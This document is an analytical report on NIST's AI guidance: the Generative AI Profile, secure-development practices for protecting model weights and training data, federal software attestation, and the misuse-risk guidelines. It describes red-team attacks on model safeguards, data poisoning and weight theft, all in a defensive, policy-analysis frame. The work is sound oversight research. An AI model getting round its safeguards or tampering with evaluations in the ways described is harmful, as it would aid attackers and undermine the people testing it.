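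Ten of the 18 actions fall under Measure. The insurer would collect real customer questions, have its staff write the correct answers from the policy documents, and count the chatbot's mistakes. Under MS-2.5-003, staff would also confirm that any clause the chatbot cites exists. Under MS-2.5-001, the insurer would avoid drawing broad conclusions from narrow or anecdotal tests, and MS-4.2-002 suggests testing in real conditions, where customers phrase questions badly or leave out facts. Under MS-2.13-001, the insurer would also ask whether its error count measures what it cares about, because a simple percentage gives a wrong answer about opening hours the same weight as a more serious one about cancer treatment.

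The Manage function covers the period after launch. The insurer monitors the chatbot for confabulation (MG-4.1-002), looks for the kinds of questions it fails on (MG-4.1-004), and records errors and near misses (MG-4.3-002). If the underlying model performs outside the limits the insurer has defined, the profile suggests retraining it or taking it out of service (MG-3.2-009).

This is a sensible programme, and probably better than most insurers would have designed alone in 2024. But the insurer chose the threshold, the test questions, the people who marked the answers and the frequency of checks. A competitor could accept 80 correct answers out of 100, test only easy questions, and cite the same action numbers. NIST does not inspect or certify either company, so a customer would have no way to tell the two programmes apart.

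### Weapons information

NIST used the same method for chemical and biological weapons, where much more is at stake. It cited research from 2023 and 2024 in which language models gave little more help than a search engine with planning a biological attack. It added that specialised biological design tools might help more than chatbots, and that anyone making a weapon would still need expertise, materials and equipment. Models have improved greatly since then, and NIST is now drafting separate guidance on measuring this kind of help.

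About 30 actions are tagged for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer would look first at GV-1.3-003, which suggests writing a test plan and a response policy before developing a highly capable model. The plan is supposed to check whether "the model may misuse" information about these weapons, which is odd wording because NIST's discussion of the risk is about people misusing the model. GV-2.1-004 suggests involving national security professionals.

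For the other functions:

- Map: identify illegal uses that exceed the company's risk tolerance (MP-1.1-004), and set a policy on dangerous material in training data (MP-4.1-005).
- Measure: verify that the system handles questions about making weapons properly (MS-2.6-006), and test regularly whether users can get around its safeguards (MS-2.6-007).
- Manage: take reasonable measures to find weapons information in training data and, where appropriate, remove it (MG-3.1-004).

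NIST does not specify which test to run, who should run it, or how much help to a would-be attacker is too much. In GV-1.3-007, it suggests having a plan to halt development or deployment of a system that poses "unacceptable negative risk", but the developer decides what is unacceptable. A company could complete every step, find that its model gives a novice substantial help with an attack, and still release it.

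Letting the insurer set its own threshold is tolerable because it knows its business, hears from customers when the chatbot is wrong, and pays for at least some of the mistakes. A developer whose model helped someone make a weapon might get no warning before the attack, and most of the harm would fall on people who had never dealt with the company. Leaving the threshold to the user therefore works least well for the risk with the worst possible outcome. NIST covered this subject in more detail in its misuse-risk guidelines.

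### From the April draft to the final text

The draft that NIST released in April 2024 had the same number of risks as the final version and about twice as many actions. The law firm Hogan Lovells put the total at more than 400. Manatt's *NIST Releases New Draft Guidance to Improve Safety, Security and Trustworthiness* described a 50-page grid of actions, compared with 34 pages in the final version. Some summaries have mixed up the two versions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) says the final text has over 400 actions, nearly double the real number.

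NIST renamed some risks, changing "CBRN information" to "CBRN information or capabilities". This was useful because a biological design tool can be dangerous without containing any secret information. NIST also moved hateful content from the entry on bias to the entry on violence.

The most important change was that NIST dropped the minimum set of actions. The draft had marked some subcategories as "foundational" and described them as the minimum to take. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), a trade group with nearly 400 member companies, counted more than 315 such actions, roughly three quarters of the total. It objected that no company should have to do all of them for every system, and that small firms would struggle most.

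The objection was reasonable, since a minimum that includes three quarters of the list does little to set priorities. NIST could have cut the foundational set to 20 or 30 actions. Instead it dropped the category, and with it the only indication of what a company should do first. SIIA had asked for less burden and more help with ranking, but the change only reduced the burden.

Other changes gave companies more room. Holistic AI, a firm that sells AI governance software, quoted a draft action on disclosing the use of generative AI to end users. In the final text, MP-5.1-003 suggests that companies "consider" disclosure in relevant contexts, after weighing the audience, the purpose and the size of the risk. The draft also had an action on making results reproducible, partly by sharing data publicly or privately. SIIA warned that this could expose trade secrets and create security risks, and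 the action does not appear in the final version.

NIST's published list has about 80 comments on the draft. OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon submitted comments, as did METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour, and the attorneys general of Tennessee and 13 other states. Anthropic and Google are not on the list, though technology trade associations are. NIST does not explain in the final text which comments led to which changes, so the influence of any one company is hard to judge.

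### Why NIST wrote a menu

Halving the list of actions did not resolve the complaint about priorities. *Credo AI's Comments on NIST's Risk Management Framework GenAI Profile* (Gamboa, 2024) asked NIST to break its actions into achievable steps, sort them by relevance, and define what evidence would show that a company had completed each one. Credo AI sells software for managing AI risk and had already built the draft into its product, so it had a commercial interest in clearer instructions, though its customers presumably had the same difficulty. NIST did not add evidence requirements.

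NIST had several reasons for its approach. It says a profile depends on the user's requirements, risk tolerance and resources, so a single set of mandatory steps would suit very few of the organisations it was writing for. It also had little confidence in the available tests, which it said might be inadequate, unsystematic or poorly matched to real use. For example, a model that does well on a professional exam written for humans may still be unreliable in that profession, so a pass could give false reassurance.

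General wording also lasts longer. Stanley makes this point about a later NIST document in *Thoughts on NIST's Draft Cybersecurity Framework Profile for AI*, saying that the text has to remain relevant as AI systems and suppliers change quickly. When the drafts came out, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said in Tech Policy Press' *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order* that they were not meant to solve problems comprehensively but would help people develop a shared vocabulary.

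These are good arguments against a universal pass mark, but weaker ones against ranking the actions or naming a few tests that every developer of the largest models should run and report in the same format, whatever the result. NIST could have suggested that in a voluntary document.

The profile is also better suited to companies that buy AI than to those that develop the most capable models. Thirty-one of the 212 actions fall under the four subcategories on suppliers and pre-trained models, and they cover contracts, approved vendors and fallback plans. Only one action, GV-1.3-003, refers to developing "highly capable models".

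Even for buyers, it is not always clear who should do what. SIIA complained that a company using someone else's model could not document where the training data came from. In the final text, NIST still suggests that companies document the data sources, training duration and technical settings of a pre-trained model (MG-3.2-003), and it lists this action under deployment and monitoring. The insurer in the earlier example could do this only if its supplier chose to disclose the information. NIST says that not every action applies to everyone and that each organisation should work out which ones do.

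The lack of a minimum matters more when the profile has legal consequences. Davis Wright Tremaine advised that companies adopting the practices might be able to use them as a defence against claims of negligence, bias or copyright infringement, and a Texas law has since referred to the profile. But a court would have to decide what counts as adopting the profile, since a company that carried out 40 of the actions and one that carried out 200 could both say they followed NIST's advice.

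### The report on synthetic content

NIST's companion report on synthetic content, AI 100-4, surveys ways to find out where digital content came from. A creator can attach metadata to a file or hide a watermark in the content itself, and detection software can try to recognise AI output afterwards. NIST published the final version in November 2024. The April draft had acknowledged that there was "no perfect solution" and discussed research gaps and the lack of international standards. SIIA thought this was inconsistent with the profile, where NIST suggested many actions that relied on the same techniques, and it asked NIST to make those actions reflect the uncertainty. The criticism still has some force, because tracing content remained one of the profile's main subjects. But some of the final actions allow for unreliable tools. Under MS-2.7-005, for instance, companies measure how often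 their methods wrongly flag authentic content or miss fakes.

### Revising the framework after July 2025

The AI Action Plan's instruction to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change named the AI RMF but not the profile, which contains plenty of similar language. The profile's information integrity risk centers on misinformation and disinformation. Under environmental impacts, NIST cites an estimate that training one language model may emit as much carbon as 300 return flights across the United States. In action MP-1.2-001, NIST suggests that teams include a wide range of demographic groups, following the wording of subcategory Map 1.2 in the framework.

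Removing these references would not change the actions on weapons, cyberattacks and confabulation. It would also not add the missing thresholds or ranking, so the plan's instruction addresses a different complaint from those companies and safety organisations made in 2024. Many of the actions on information integrity concern the origin of content, and NIST could probably keep them under another label.

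Changing the numbering would cause more trouble, because every action code in the profile depends on a subcategory number. If NIST deleted or renumbered subcategories, the codes would no longer match the framework, and companies that had organised their records around the codes would have to reorganise them.

The revision is still unfinished after more than 16 months, nearly as long as NIST took to write the original. The government has said it wants to change the framework and the profile that companies now have, but it has published no replacement for either.

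NIST has continued to work on new profiles. Its AI web page, *Super intelligence* (2017, last modified September 2026), lists a concept note for an AI RMF profile on critical infrastructure. A concept note comes before a draft, so this work is at an early stage. The new profile would presumably be voluntary, unlike the infrastructure guidelines that Biden wanted regulators to mandate.

A profile on cybersecurity is further along. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) published a preliminary draft of the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. The profile builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which many companies already use, rather than on the AI RMF.

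An industry coalition asked NIST to explain more explicitly how its frameworks work together, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law. The request is fair, since a company using generative AI could soon have to reconcile the AI RMF, the Generative AI Profile, the SSDF and the Cyber AI Profile. Stanley wanted enough structure for organisations to make repeatable decisions and produce comparable evidence. Credo AI had asked for something similar in the Generative AI Profile in 2024.

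## The secure-development guidance for AI models

NIST published the order's other companion document, SP 800-218A, on the same day as the Generative AI Profile. It is narrower, covering how to protect AI models from tampering and theft while developers build them. It extends the SSDF, NIST's framework for ordinary software. Between June 2024 and January 2026, many companies that sold software to the federal government had to sign a statement that they followed parts of the SSDF. This requirement gave the SSDF a force that the Generative AI Profile lacked, but the statement never included the additions for AI.

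### The framework for ordinary software

NIST first defined the SSDF in a white paper in April 2020, according to NIST (2022). Later that year, the US government discovered that intruders had hidden malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, a company whose network software many agencies used. Biden responded on 12 May 2021 with Executive Order 14028, on cybersecurity, which made the SSDF important. He told NIST to issue guidance on securing the software supply chain, and OMB to make agencies comply with it. NIST held a workshop, received more than 150 position papers and published version 1.1 of the SSDF in February 2022.

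*Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1* (Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson, 2022) has 19 practices in four groups. Each practice has one or more tasks, with examples of how a company might carry them out.

| Group | Aim | Example of an addition for AI in SP 800-218A |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the Organization (PO) | Get staff, processes and tools ready for secure development | Monitor development environments continuously for suspicious activity (PO.5.3) |
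| Protect the Software (PS) | Prevent tampering and unauthorised access | Protect model weights (PS.1.3) |
| Produce Well-Secured Software (PW) | Release software with few vulnerabilities | Check training data for tampering (PW.3.1) |
| Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV) | Find and fix remaining flaws, and prevent similar ones | Decide when to stop using a model or return to an earlier version (RV.2.2) |

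The framework describes the results a company should achieve and lets the company choose how to achieve them. For example, it recommends storing code so that only authorised people and tools can reach it, and one suggested method is to have the code's owner approve every change. NIST leaves each company to define terms such as "sensitive data" and "well-secured". As with the AI RMF, this means almost anyone can use the document, but it is hard to check whether a company has followed it.

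### What NIST added for AI

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) keeps this structure and adds six tasks. It rates all 48 tasks by priority (21 high, 22 medium and 5 low) and separates recommendations (what a company should do) from considerations (what it should think about doing). Companies may still adapt or omit items. Commenters had wanted a priority ranking like this in the Generative AI Profile, but it was probably easier to produce for cybersecurity, a single subject with decades of established practice.

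Four of the new tasks concern training data. A model's behaviour depends on its data as well as its code, so an attacker who plants material in the data may be able to change what the model does, which is called data poisoning. NIST asks developers to protect the data from unauthorised access and changes, analyse it for signs of poisoning and tampering before using it, record where it came from, and include examples of attacks in training and testing. When developers do not know where their data came from, NIST asks them to document that.

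NIST wrote the guidance for companies that produce models, companies that build products on those models, and organisations that buy the products. An insurer that buys a chatbot is in the last group. It could sign an agreement with its supplier, and perhaps with the model's developer, on who does each task and how each party will attest that it did so. A company that builds on someone else's model should verify the model's origin and scan it for malicious content before use.

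NIST does not assign the individual tasks to any of the three, so they have to negotiate who does what. This is sensible when they have similar bargaining power. An insurer that wants a large AI developer to document its security would have much less influence than a government department with a big contract.

### Protecting model weights

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Practice PS.1 covers protecting the weights. In the original SSDF, this practice had one task, on code. Booth and colleagues extended it to data and gave it three tasks, all rated high priority.

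Suppose a developer has just finished training a large model and has copies of the weights on its main storage system and on its researchers' machines.

Under PS.1.1, the developer would protect the weights as it protects secret source code. It would list every person and program able to read the files, and remove access from those that do not need it. NIST recommends allowing only indirect access to weights, so a researcher could send the model questions through an internal service but could not open or copy the files. The developer would also store its reward models, which score a model's answers during training, separately from the model itself. NIST gives no reason, but presumably this would keep an intruder who reached one store from altering both. NIST lists preventing all human access to weights and confining all development to approved environments only as considerations.

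PS.1.2 covers the data used to train and test the model. The developer would monitor this data for leaks and unauthorised changes, and would consider keeping a secure copy, which could help investigators find the cause if the model later misbehaved.

PS.1.3 covers the weights and the model's configuration settings. The developer would keep them apart from the training data and watch continuously for copying or alteration. NIST then recommends additional measures in proportion to the risk, and gives five examples:

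- Encryption makes a stolen file useless without the key.
- A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The developer records it after training, and a different fingerprint later shows that someone has changed the file.
- A digital signature shows who produced the file.
- Multi-party authorisation means, for instance, that two people must approve any export of the weights, so an attacker who bribes or hacks one employee does not succeed.
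- An air-gapped environment has no connection to outside networks.

Other tasks support the practice. Under PW.1.1 the developer would include weight theft in its analysis of likely attacks, and under PO.5.3 its monitoring tools would flag risky-looking activity around the model. Weights would be much harder to steal from a developer that did all of this than from one that let its whole research staff copy the files.

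### The limits against a state attacker

NIST does not specify which attackers these measures should stop. A criminal group and a foreign intelligence service differ greatly in money, patience and access to insiders, and NIST's term "risk-proportionate" lets the developer decide which to prepare for. The strongest measures are only examples within one recommendation, so a developer could choose hashes alone, which would reveal tampering but not prevent theft.

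Another problem is that SP 800-218A covers the development of AI systems but not their deployment and operation. Once a developer sells access to its model, it has to keep copies of the weights on the machines that run it for customers, often in several data centres, and a capable thief could steal them from there instead. None of the recommendations for AI covers vetting staff, guarding buildings or checking the hardware. The document lists penetration testing, in which hired specialists try to break in, as one of several possible tests, but doesn't specify how skilled the testers should be.

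This gap is understandable in a document for every producer of generative AI, since few of them are likely targets for an intelligence service. But it is serious for the few that are, and the 2023 order had asked for guidance on dual-use foundation models in particular.

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights, published about two months before NIST's final text, describes five security levels, each tied to a stronger class of attacker. The highest is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND also recommends programmes against insider threats and outside testers who imitate the relevant attackers. Levels like these could give customers and officials a common way to ask developers which attackers they can withstand, which the SSDF does not provide.

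In December 2025, NIST released a draft of version 1.2 of its secure-development framework, which covers ordinary software (*Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2 is Available for Public Comment*, 2025). The draft adds one practice for improving a company's security processes over time and another for making software updates reliable, so neither is aimed at the theft of model weights. NIST planned to finish the update by 31 March 2026, but its web page on the framework, updated on 13 April, still described version 1.1 as the defined version.

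### How suppliers came to attest

In September 2022, OMB made the framework a condition of selling software to the government. Its memorandum *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain through Secure Software Development* (2022), numbered M-22-18, told agencies to use only software whose producers could attest to following secure development practices described in NIST's guidance. The requirement applied to software developed after 14 September 2022 and to older products with a major new version after that date. Neither NIST nor OMB needed any power over software companies for this, because the government was the customer.

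The memorandum gave agencies 270 days to collect statements for critical software, meaning software with functions such as privileged access to a system, and 365 days for the rest. Two days before the first deadline, OMB's *Update to Memorandum M-22-18, Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (2023) postponed both until after the standard form was ready. It also exempted free, publicly available proprietary software and confirmed that agencies did not need statements from the makers of components inside a product. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published the form, *Secure Software Development Attestation Form* (2024), on 11 March. Agencies had to start collecting it for critical software on 8 June, just over three years after Biden's cybersecurity order.

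The form took its practices from the SSDF but covered only part of it. *Minimum Attestation References*, a guide from the software security company Chainguard, matches the form's items to SSDF tasks. For example, separating and protecting the environments where a company builds its software corresponds to PO.5.1. The company's chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, had to sign the form, which included a warning that a wilfully false statement could be a crime.

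Few other uses of NIST guidance affected sales as directly as the secure-software attestation. Under the Department of Commerce's *Interim Procedures for the Collection of Secure Software Development Attestations* (2024), officials had to look for an alternative product if a supplier could neither sign the attestation nor provide other documentation. If no alternative existed, they could ask OMB for a waiver. The purchase was on hold until OMB replied, and was cancelled if OMB refused.

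Agencies could demand an independent assessment for important products, but the minimum was the supplier's own statement that it followed the required practices. This reliance on the supplier's word was a weakness shared with defence contractors' self-assessments. A supplier that could not attest to some practices could list them, describe its other protections and submit a plan to adopt the missing practices. If the agency found this satisfactory, it could keep using the software while it asked OMB for more time.

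The requirement probably changed little at careful companies. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner writes that his industry group, SAFECode, did not find it "especially burdensome" and was mainly concerned that the form covered only a subset of the SSDF. He thinks any organisation with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the framework. The form would therefore have mattered most for suppliers without such a programme, who were also the most tempted to sign without doing the work.

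### The 2025 orders and the 2026 reversal

Revoking the 2023 AI order did not affect the requirement, because it rested on the 2021 cybersecurity order and OMB's memoranda. Biden tried to strengthen it in his last week in office with a cybersecurity order on 16 January 2025, which set new attestation requirements and called for updates to NIST guidance (Friedman 2025, *Biden cyber EO addresses security of software supply chains, government cyber initiatives*). Anchore, a company that sells software security tools, listed verification by CISA and legal consequences for non-compliance among the main changes. These changes would have addressed the weakness in checking.

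Trump kept part of that order. In June 2025, his Executive Order 14306 removed the new attestation provisions but directed NIST to update the SSDF, which led to the draft of version 1.2. The June order left OMB's memoranda in place, so suppliers still had to sign the existing form.

OMB ended the government-wide requirement on 23 January 2026 with a two-page memorandum, M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, which rescinded both earlier memoranda. OMB wrote that they had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" and had neglected insecure hardware. The hardware criticism is fair, since the form was about software development. The claim of burden is harder to reconcile with Lipner's account, although SAFECode represents companies with established security programmes, and a small supplier may have had a different experience.

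The requirement had been in force for less than 20 months. OMB had used federal purchasing power to attach consequences to NIST's text without a new law, but it could remove them just as easily.

### What suppliers must do now

No government-wide rule now requires software suppliers to attest that they follow the SSDF. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) describes the earlier tools as discretionary resources. Agencies must still inventory their software and hardware and have policies for judging its security. They may still use the attestation form, and may require suppliers by contract to provide a list of a product's components on request.

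Suppliers therefore have to meet whatever requirements each agency sets. A company with five federal customers could sign the old form for one, answer a different questionnaire for another and get no request from the other three. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes this as a move away from a "one-size fits-all" approach.

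Some agencies' procedures may have outlasted OMB's. The Commerce Department wrote in 2024 that its procedure would remain in effect until it was rescinded or incorporated into the government's general purchasing rules, so its suppliers would need to ask whether it still applies.

### The AI additions and the attestation

The attestation form was more than four months old when NIST published SP 800-218A, and the form's minimum practices came from the 2021 order and the original SSDF. Suppliers attested only to the practices listed on the form, so OMB and CISA would have had to change it to add the AI practices. M-22-18 did require agencies to comply with NIST's guidance "and any subsequent updates", but that wording is a weak basis for treating SP 800-218A as an update, because NIST presented it as a supplement and left SSDF version 1.1 in force.

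An AI company that sold software to an agency, including cloud services, had to sign an attestation for it. The attestation would have covered matters such as the security of the company's build environments, but not the new tasks on weights and training data. If another company built the product and used the AI developer's model as a component, the agency would have collected an attestation only from the seller, so the developer, which held the weights, might not have signed one.

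OMB's M-26-05 lists SP 800-218 "and associated appendices" among its optional references but does not name SP 800-218A, which is a separate publication. NIST still offers SP 800-218A. In January 2025, NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* (2025) described it as supporting the 2023 order, but by April 2026 the page no longer included that sentence. An agency that buys access to a powerful model can still write PS.1.3 into the contract, alongside OMB's separate rules on agencies' use of AI. The agency would have to decide for itself which attackers the developer should be able to withstand and what evidence to accept.

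## The red-teaming and misuse-risk guidelines

People can misuse a dangerous model without stealing it, for example by opening an account and asking for help with a cyberattack. NIST's misuse-risk guidelines, numbered AI 800-1, cover this problem, and they address the companies that build the most capable models more directly than anything else NIST wrote under the 2023 order. NIST released the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), on the order's deadline of 26 July. A much longer draft followed on 15 January 2025, but NIST had not finalized the guidelines when Trump revoked the order five days later.

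The guidelines cover deliberate misuse that harms public safety or national security, such as getting help with weapons or cyberattacks, or making sexual images of children or non-consenting adults. They do not cover accidents. The July draft also listed aiding deception as a possible misuse, but the institute removed this in January.

### Seven objectives

The table uses the objectives from the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the January draft.

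| Objective | What a developer does |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify potential misuse risk | Forecast the model's abilities, list who might misuse it and how, and estimate the likelihood and harm |
| 2. Plan to manage misuse risk | Match expected abilities to safeguards and set aside time and staff for them |
| 3. Protect the model from unauthorised access (if necessary) | Assess the risk of theft, and halt development if security is too weak |
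| 4. Measure misuse risk | Test for dangerous abilities and red-team the safeguards |
| 5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployments | Add safeguards, assess the remaining risk and decide on release |
| 6. Monitor and respond to misuse | Watch for misuse, protect outside researchers and pay people who report flaws |
| 7. Disclose misuse risk management practices | Publish regular reports and share information about incidents |

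The institute divides these objectives into 20 practices. For each one, it gives recommendations and lists documents that could show how a developer carried it out. For a red-teaming exercise, the list includes the team's goal, expertise, time and access to the model, with a summary of the results. Credo AI had asked NIST to include something like this in the Generative AI Profile, but NIST did not. Developers may use other practices, and the institute suggests that those who do so document why their practices work at least as well.

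Only one of the 20 practices is mainly about red-teaming, although the order had called for red-teaming guidelines. The wider scope makes sense because a red team's failure to get past a model's safeguards means little unless the developer knows which attackers it is worried about and how the model could help them.

### From threat profile to release decision

A developer planning a new model may want to know whether criminals could use it for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

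The developer starts before training by looking at models already in use that probably have similar abilities, which the institute calls proxy models (Practice 1.1). It uses what people have done with those models to forecast what the new one will do. Under Practice 1.2, it writes a threat profile that names the attacker (here a criminal group with moderate skills), the chain of tasks the group has to complete, how the model could help with each task, and the harm at the end. The chain matters because a model that writes perfect ransom notes adds little if the group still cannot get into the victim's network. The developer would write a separate profile for a foreign intelligence service, which has different goals and better hackers. It then estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be (Practice 1.3).

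In Practice 4.1, which covers the evaluation, the institute suggests starting with cheap automated tests. In a capture-the-flag test, for example, the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer and find a hidden piece of text. If the new model does worse than models that anyone can already use, it is probably not much better than they are at real attacks. A high score is harder to interpret, because the puzzles are smaller than real systems and are designed to be solvable, but it is a reason to pay for more realistic tests, such as an attack on a simulated company network.

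The developer has to try hard to make the model succeed, using better prompts, suitable tools and extra training, because criminals will do the same after release and will have more time. The developer should also keep test material out of the training data, since a model that has already seen the answers looks more capable than it is.

Suppose the tests show that the model could do much of the group's work, so the developer trains it to refuse that work and adds a filter to block suspicious requests. Practice 4.2 calls for a red team to attack these safeguards. The team gets a fixed goal, such as making the model carry out an intrusion on a test network through an ordinary customer account. It also gets at least as much information as a real attacker would have. If the red team has two weeks and the criminals have a year, the institute suggests making up the difference, for instance by giving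 the team more access or splitting the task into easier parts. Otherwise the team's failure may only mean that it ran out of time.

The developer then assesses the remaining risk and decides what to do (Practices 5.2 and 5.3). If the risk is too high, it can add safeguards, take more time to measure, or release the model to fewer people. In the appendix on cyber misuse, the institute suggests that developers could give verified defenders early access to a model that is good at finding software flaws. It warns that many organisations are slow to install fixes and that some old systems can no longer receive them. It also suggests leaving a margin of safety, because attackers will keep finding new methods after release, and widening it when a risk is severe or uncertain.

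This sequence is more useful to a frontier developer than the Generative AI Profile, because each step supplies what the next one needs. But as in NIST's other AI guidance, the developer decides how much risk is acceptable, even if its red team succeeds.

### Marginal risk

The January draft applies only to marginal risk, the institute's term for the risk a model adds to what attackers can already do. According to a calculation in the cyber appendix, if a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time, the attacker can carry out 25% more attacks in the same period.

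The table extends this with invented figures. A criminal group needs 10 days per attack, including two days of research on the victim, and each attack causes $1 million of damage. An existing model cuts the research to one day, and the new model does all the research.

| Tools | Days per attack | Attacks in 360 days | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 36 | $36 million |
| Existing model | 9 | 40 | $40 million |
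| New model | 8 | 45 | $45 million |

The new model adds $9 million of damage (25%) compared with no AI, and $5 million (12.5%) compared with the existing model. Two developers could therefore report quite different risks for the same model if they chose different baselines.

The institute warns that real effects are less simple, because additional victims may be harder to attack than the first ones, and cheaper attacks may attract more criminals. For rare disasters, it suggests multiplying the damage by the increase in likelihood. If a model raised the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack from 1% to 1.5%, its marginal risk would be $50 million a year.

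In July, the institute had told developers to compare a model with the other tools available to an attacker, but it had not used the term "marginal risk." The Frontier Model Forum (2024), a nonprofit that AI developers support, asked it to say whether it was adopting a marginal-risk approach, and gave online search as an example of a comparison. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (2024) wanted the comparison to include AI models already released as well as older technology. The argument for both comparisons is that delaying a model does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

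The weakness of the Princeton baseline is that if developers compare each model only with the one before it, harm can keep growing without any single release looking alarming. A fixed baseline, such as what an attacker could do without any AI, would show the total increase, but it would also attribute to a new model harm that older ones already make possible. The institute mentions both existing models and other digital tools as points of comparison and leaves the choice to the developer. A developer could reasonably report results against both baselines.

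Marginal risk is also the wrong measure for some harms. The Frontier Model Forum gave the example of bias, saying that whether a system is biased at all matters more than how it compares with others.

### What changed between July and January

NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* is 58 pages long, up from 19 in the earlier version, not counting the endnotes. It credits comments from more than 70 experts and lists the main additions, which are more material on marginal risk, open models and the roles of other companies, and new appendices on test methods, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse. The list leaves out several changes that made the guidelines less demanding.

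| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | The developer defines a threshold for each threat profile | The developer considers the risk in light of its tolerance |
| Red teams | External experts who are meaningfully independent of the developer | Independence is one factor in choosing the team |
| Release too risky | Modify, delay or cancel it | Modify or delay it |
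| Safeguards inadequate during development | Change the plan or do not develop the model | Change the plan, including by delaying development if necessary |
| Sharing information about risk management | With independent recipients who can hold the developer to account | With other companies and bodies, to advance safety science |

Most of these edits are small, but together they give developers more room. The first matters most, because a developer that sets its limit before testing will find it awkward to release a model that exceeds it, while one that decides afterwards can adjust the limit to fit the result. This is presumably why the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) asked the institute to recommend that companies determine unacceptable levels before they measure. The January draft did keep one firm recommendation on development, which is that developers should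 adjust or halt work on a model that has to stay secret to be safe if the risk of theft is too high.

There was a reasonable case against the July thresholds. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues at GovAI wrote that developers should not decide on deployment by comparing estimated risk with a risk threshold, meaning a limit on the probability and severity of harm. They wanted the institute to include thresholds based on what a model can do and which safeguards that ability requires. Tests can measure an ability more directly than the probability of an attack. Practice 2.1 of the January draft partly adopts this approach by having the developer match expected abilities to safeguards, but the institute does not ask the developer to name an ability that would rule out release.

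The appendices are the most valuable addition because they turn general advice into methods. The institute compares several kinds of test in the appendix on chemical and biological misuse. Sets of exam-style questions are quick and cheap. Uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without a model's help, take far more work but give better evidence. The institute suggests looking closely at the most successful participants, not only the average. This is good advice for weapons because one capable attacker may be enough to cause harm.

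The same appendix sorts abilities by how much legitimate use they have. Help with general research might require only an identity check and monitoring. Help with laboratory work might also require proof that the user belongs to a recognised institution. The institute suggests highly restricted access to anything that mainly helps people spread a dangerous agent. These tiers are closer to a usable rule than most of the main text.

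For cyber misuse, the institute suggests checking whether a model lets attackers carry out more attacks, helps them succeed more often, or enables people who could not have attempted an attack before to do so. Testing is easier here because a developer can run a model against real software in an isolated environment. The institute still found few good tests of a model's ability to carry out complete attacks on networks or manipulate people.

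### Unproven practices

Software companies objected that the institute was recommending practices that nobody yet knew how to do well. In its July draft, the institute listed seven unsolved problems, including weak methods for testing safeguards and the difficulty of imitating a real attacker, then recommended practices that depend on solving them.

SIIA (2024), the software trade group that had also objected to the draft Generative AI Profile, asked the institute to label a practice "aspirational" wherever no technical guidance existed for it. Its main reason was that lawmakers had begun to build NIST guidance into statutes, and it cited Colorado's AI law. A regulator might one day require a company to carry out a practice that the institute had offered only as an aspiration. The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits that promotes open AI development, made a similar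 point and asked the institute to recommend research into safety methods instead of presuming that they existed.

The institute did not add the label. In July it described each objective as "an aspirational outcome", and in January it changed this to "a target outcome". But it added in a footnote that some objectives may be hard to achieve fully with current science, so the practices might only help a developer make progress toward them.

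SIIA's worry is fair, since lawmakers may refer to a practice in a law without taking account of a footnote. But many developers would have read the label as permission to skip a practice, even though several of the practices need no new science. Any company can list the attackers it is worried about or record how long its red team had. It would have been better to mark the uncertain methods one by one, as the institute partly did in the appendices.

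SIIA and the Frontier Model Forum also warned against publishing too much about tests. Attackers could learn how to get around safeguards, and published questions could end up in later models' training data and spoil the test. The forum suggested publishing some questions and keeping the rest secret. In January, the institute acknowledged that a developer might share sensitive details only with national security authorities.

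### Open models and other companies

Anyone can download an open model's weights and run the model on their own machines, so the developer cannot monitor how people use it, block a user or withdraw it. Many of the July recommendations assumed the developer could do these things, so the AI Alliance argued that Objectives 5 and 6, on release and monitoring, burdened open models most. A researcher at the Mercatus Center (2024) wrote that the draft treated open-source AI as "something of an inconvenient afterthought". The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked for guidelines tailored to open and closed models.

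Open-model developers wanted the guidelines to use marginal risk mainly because releasing an open model adds little risk if a closed model already offers attackers the same help. They pointed to a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce agency, which used the idea to argue that open models should not face stricter limits than systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits.

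This is a good argument against singling out open models as a class, but open and closed releases still differ. Developers' lack of control over open models makes the practices hard to follow and mistakes harder to correct. The institute noted in both drafts that developers have very few options once the weights are public. The developer of an open model that is well ahead of other models therefore has reason to be more careful than the developer of a closed one.

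In January, the institute suggested that developers first offer a model through a controlled service and consider releasing its weights later. It also suggested that developers of open models keep a channel for reporting misuse and work with the websites that host the weights. The AI Alliance later said that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

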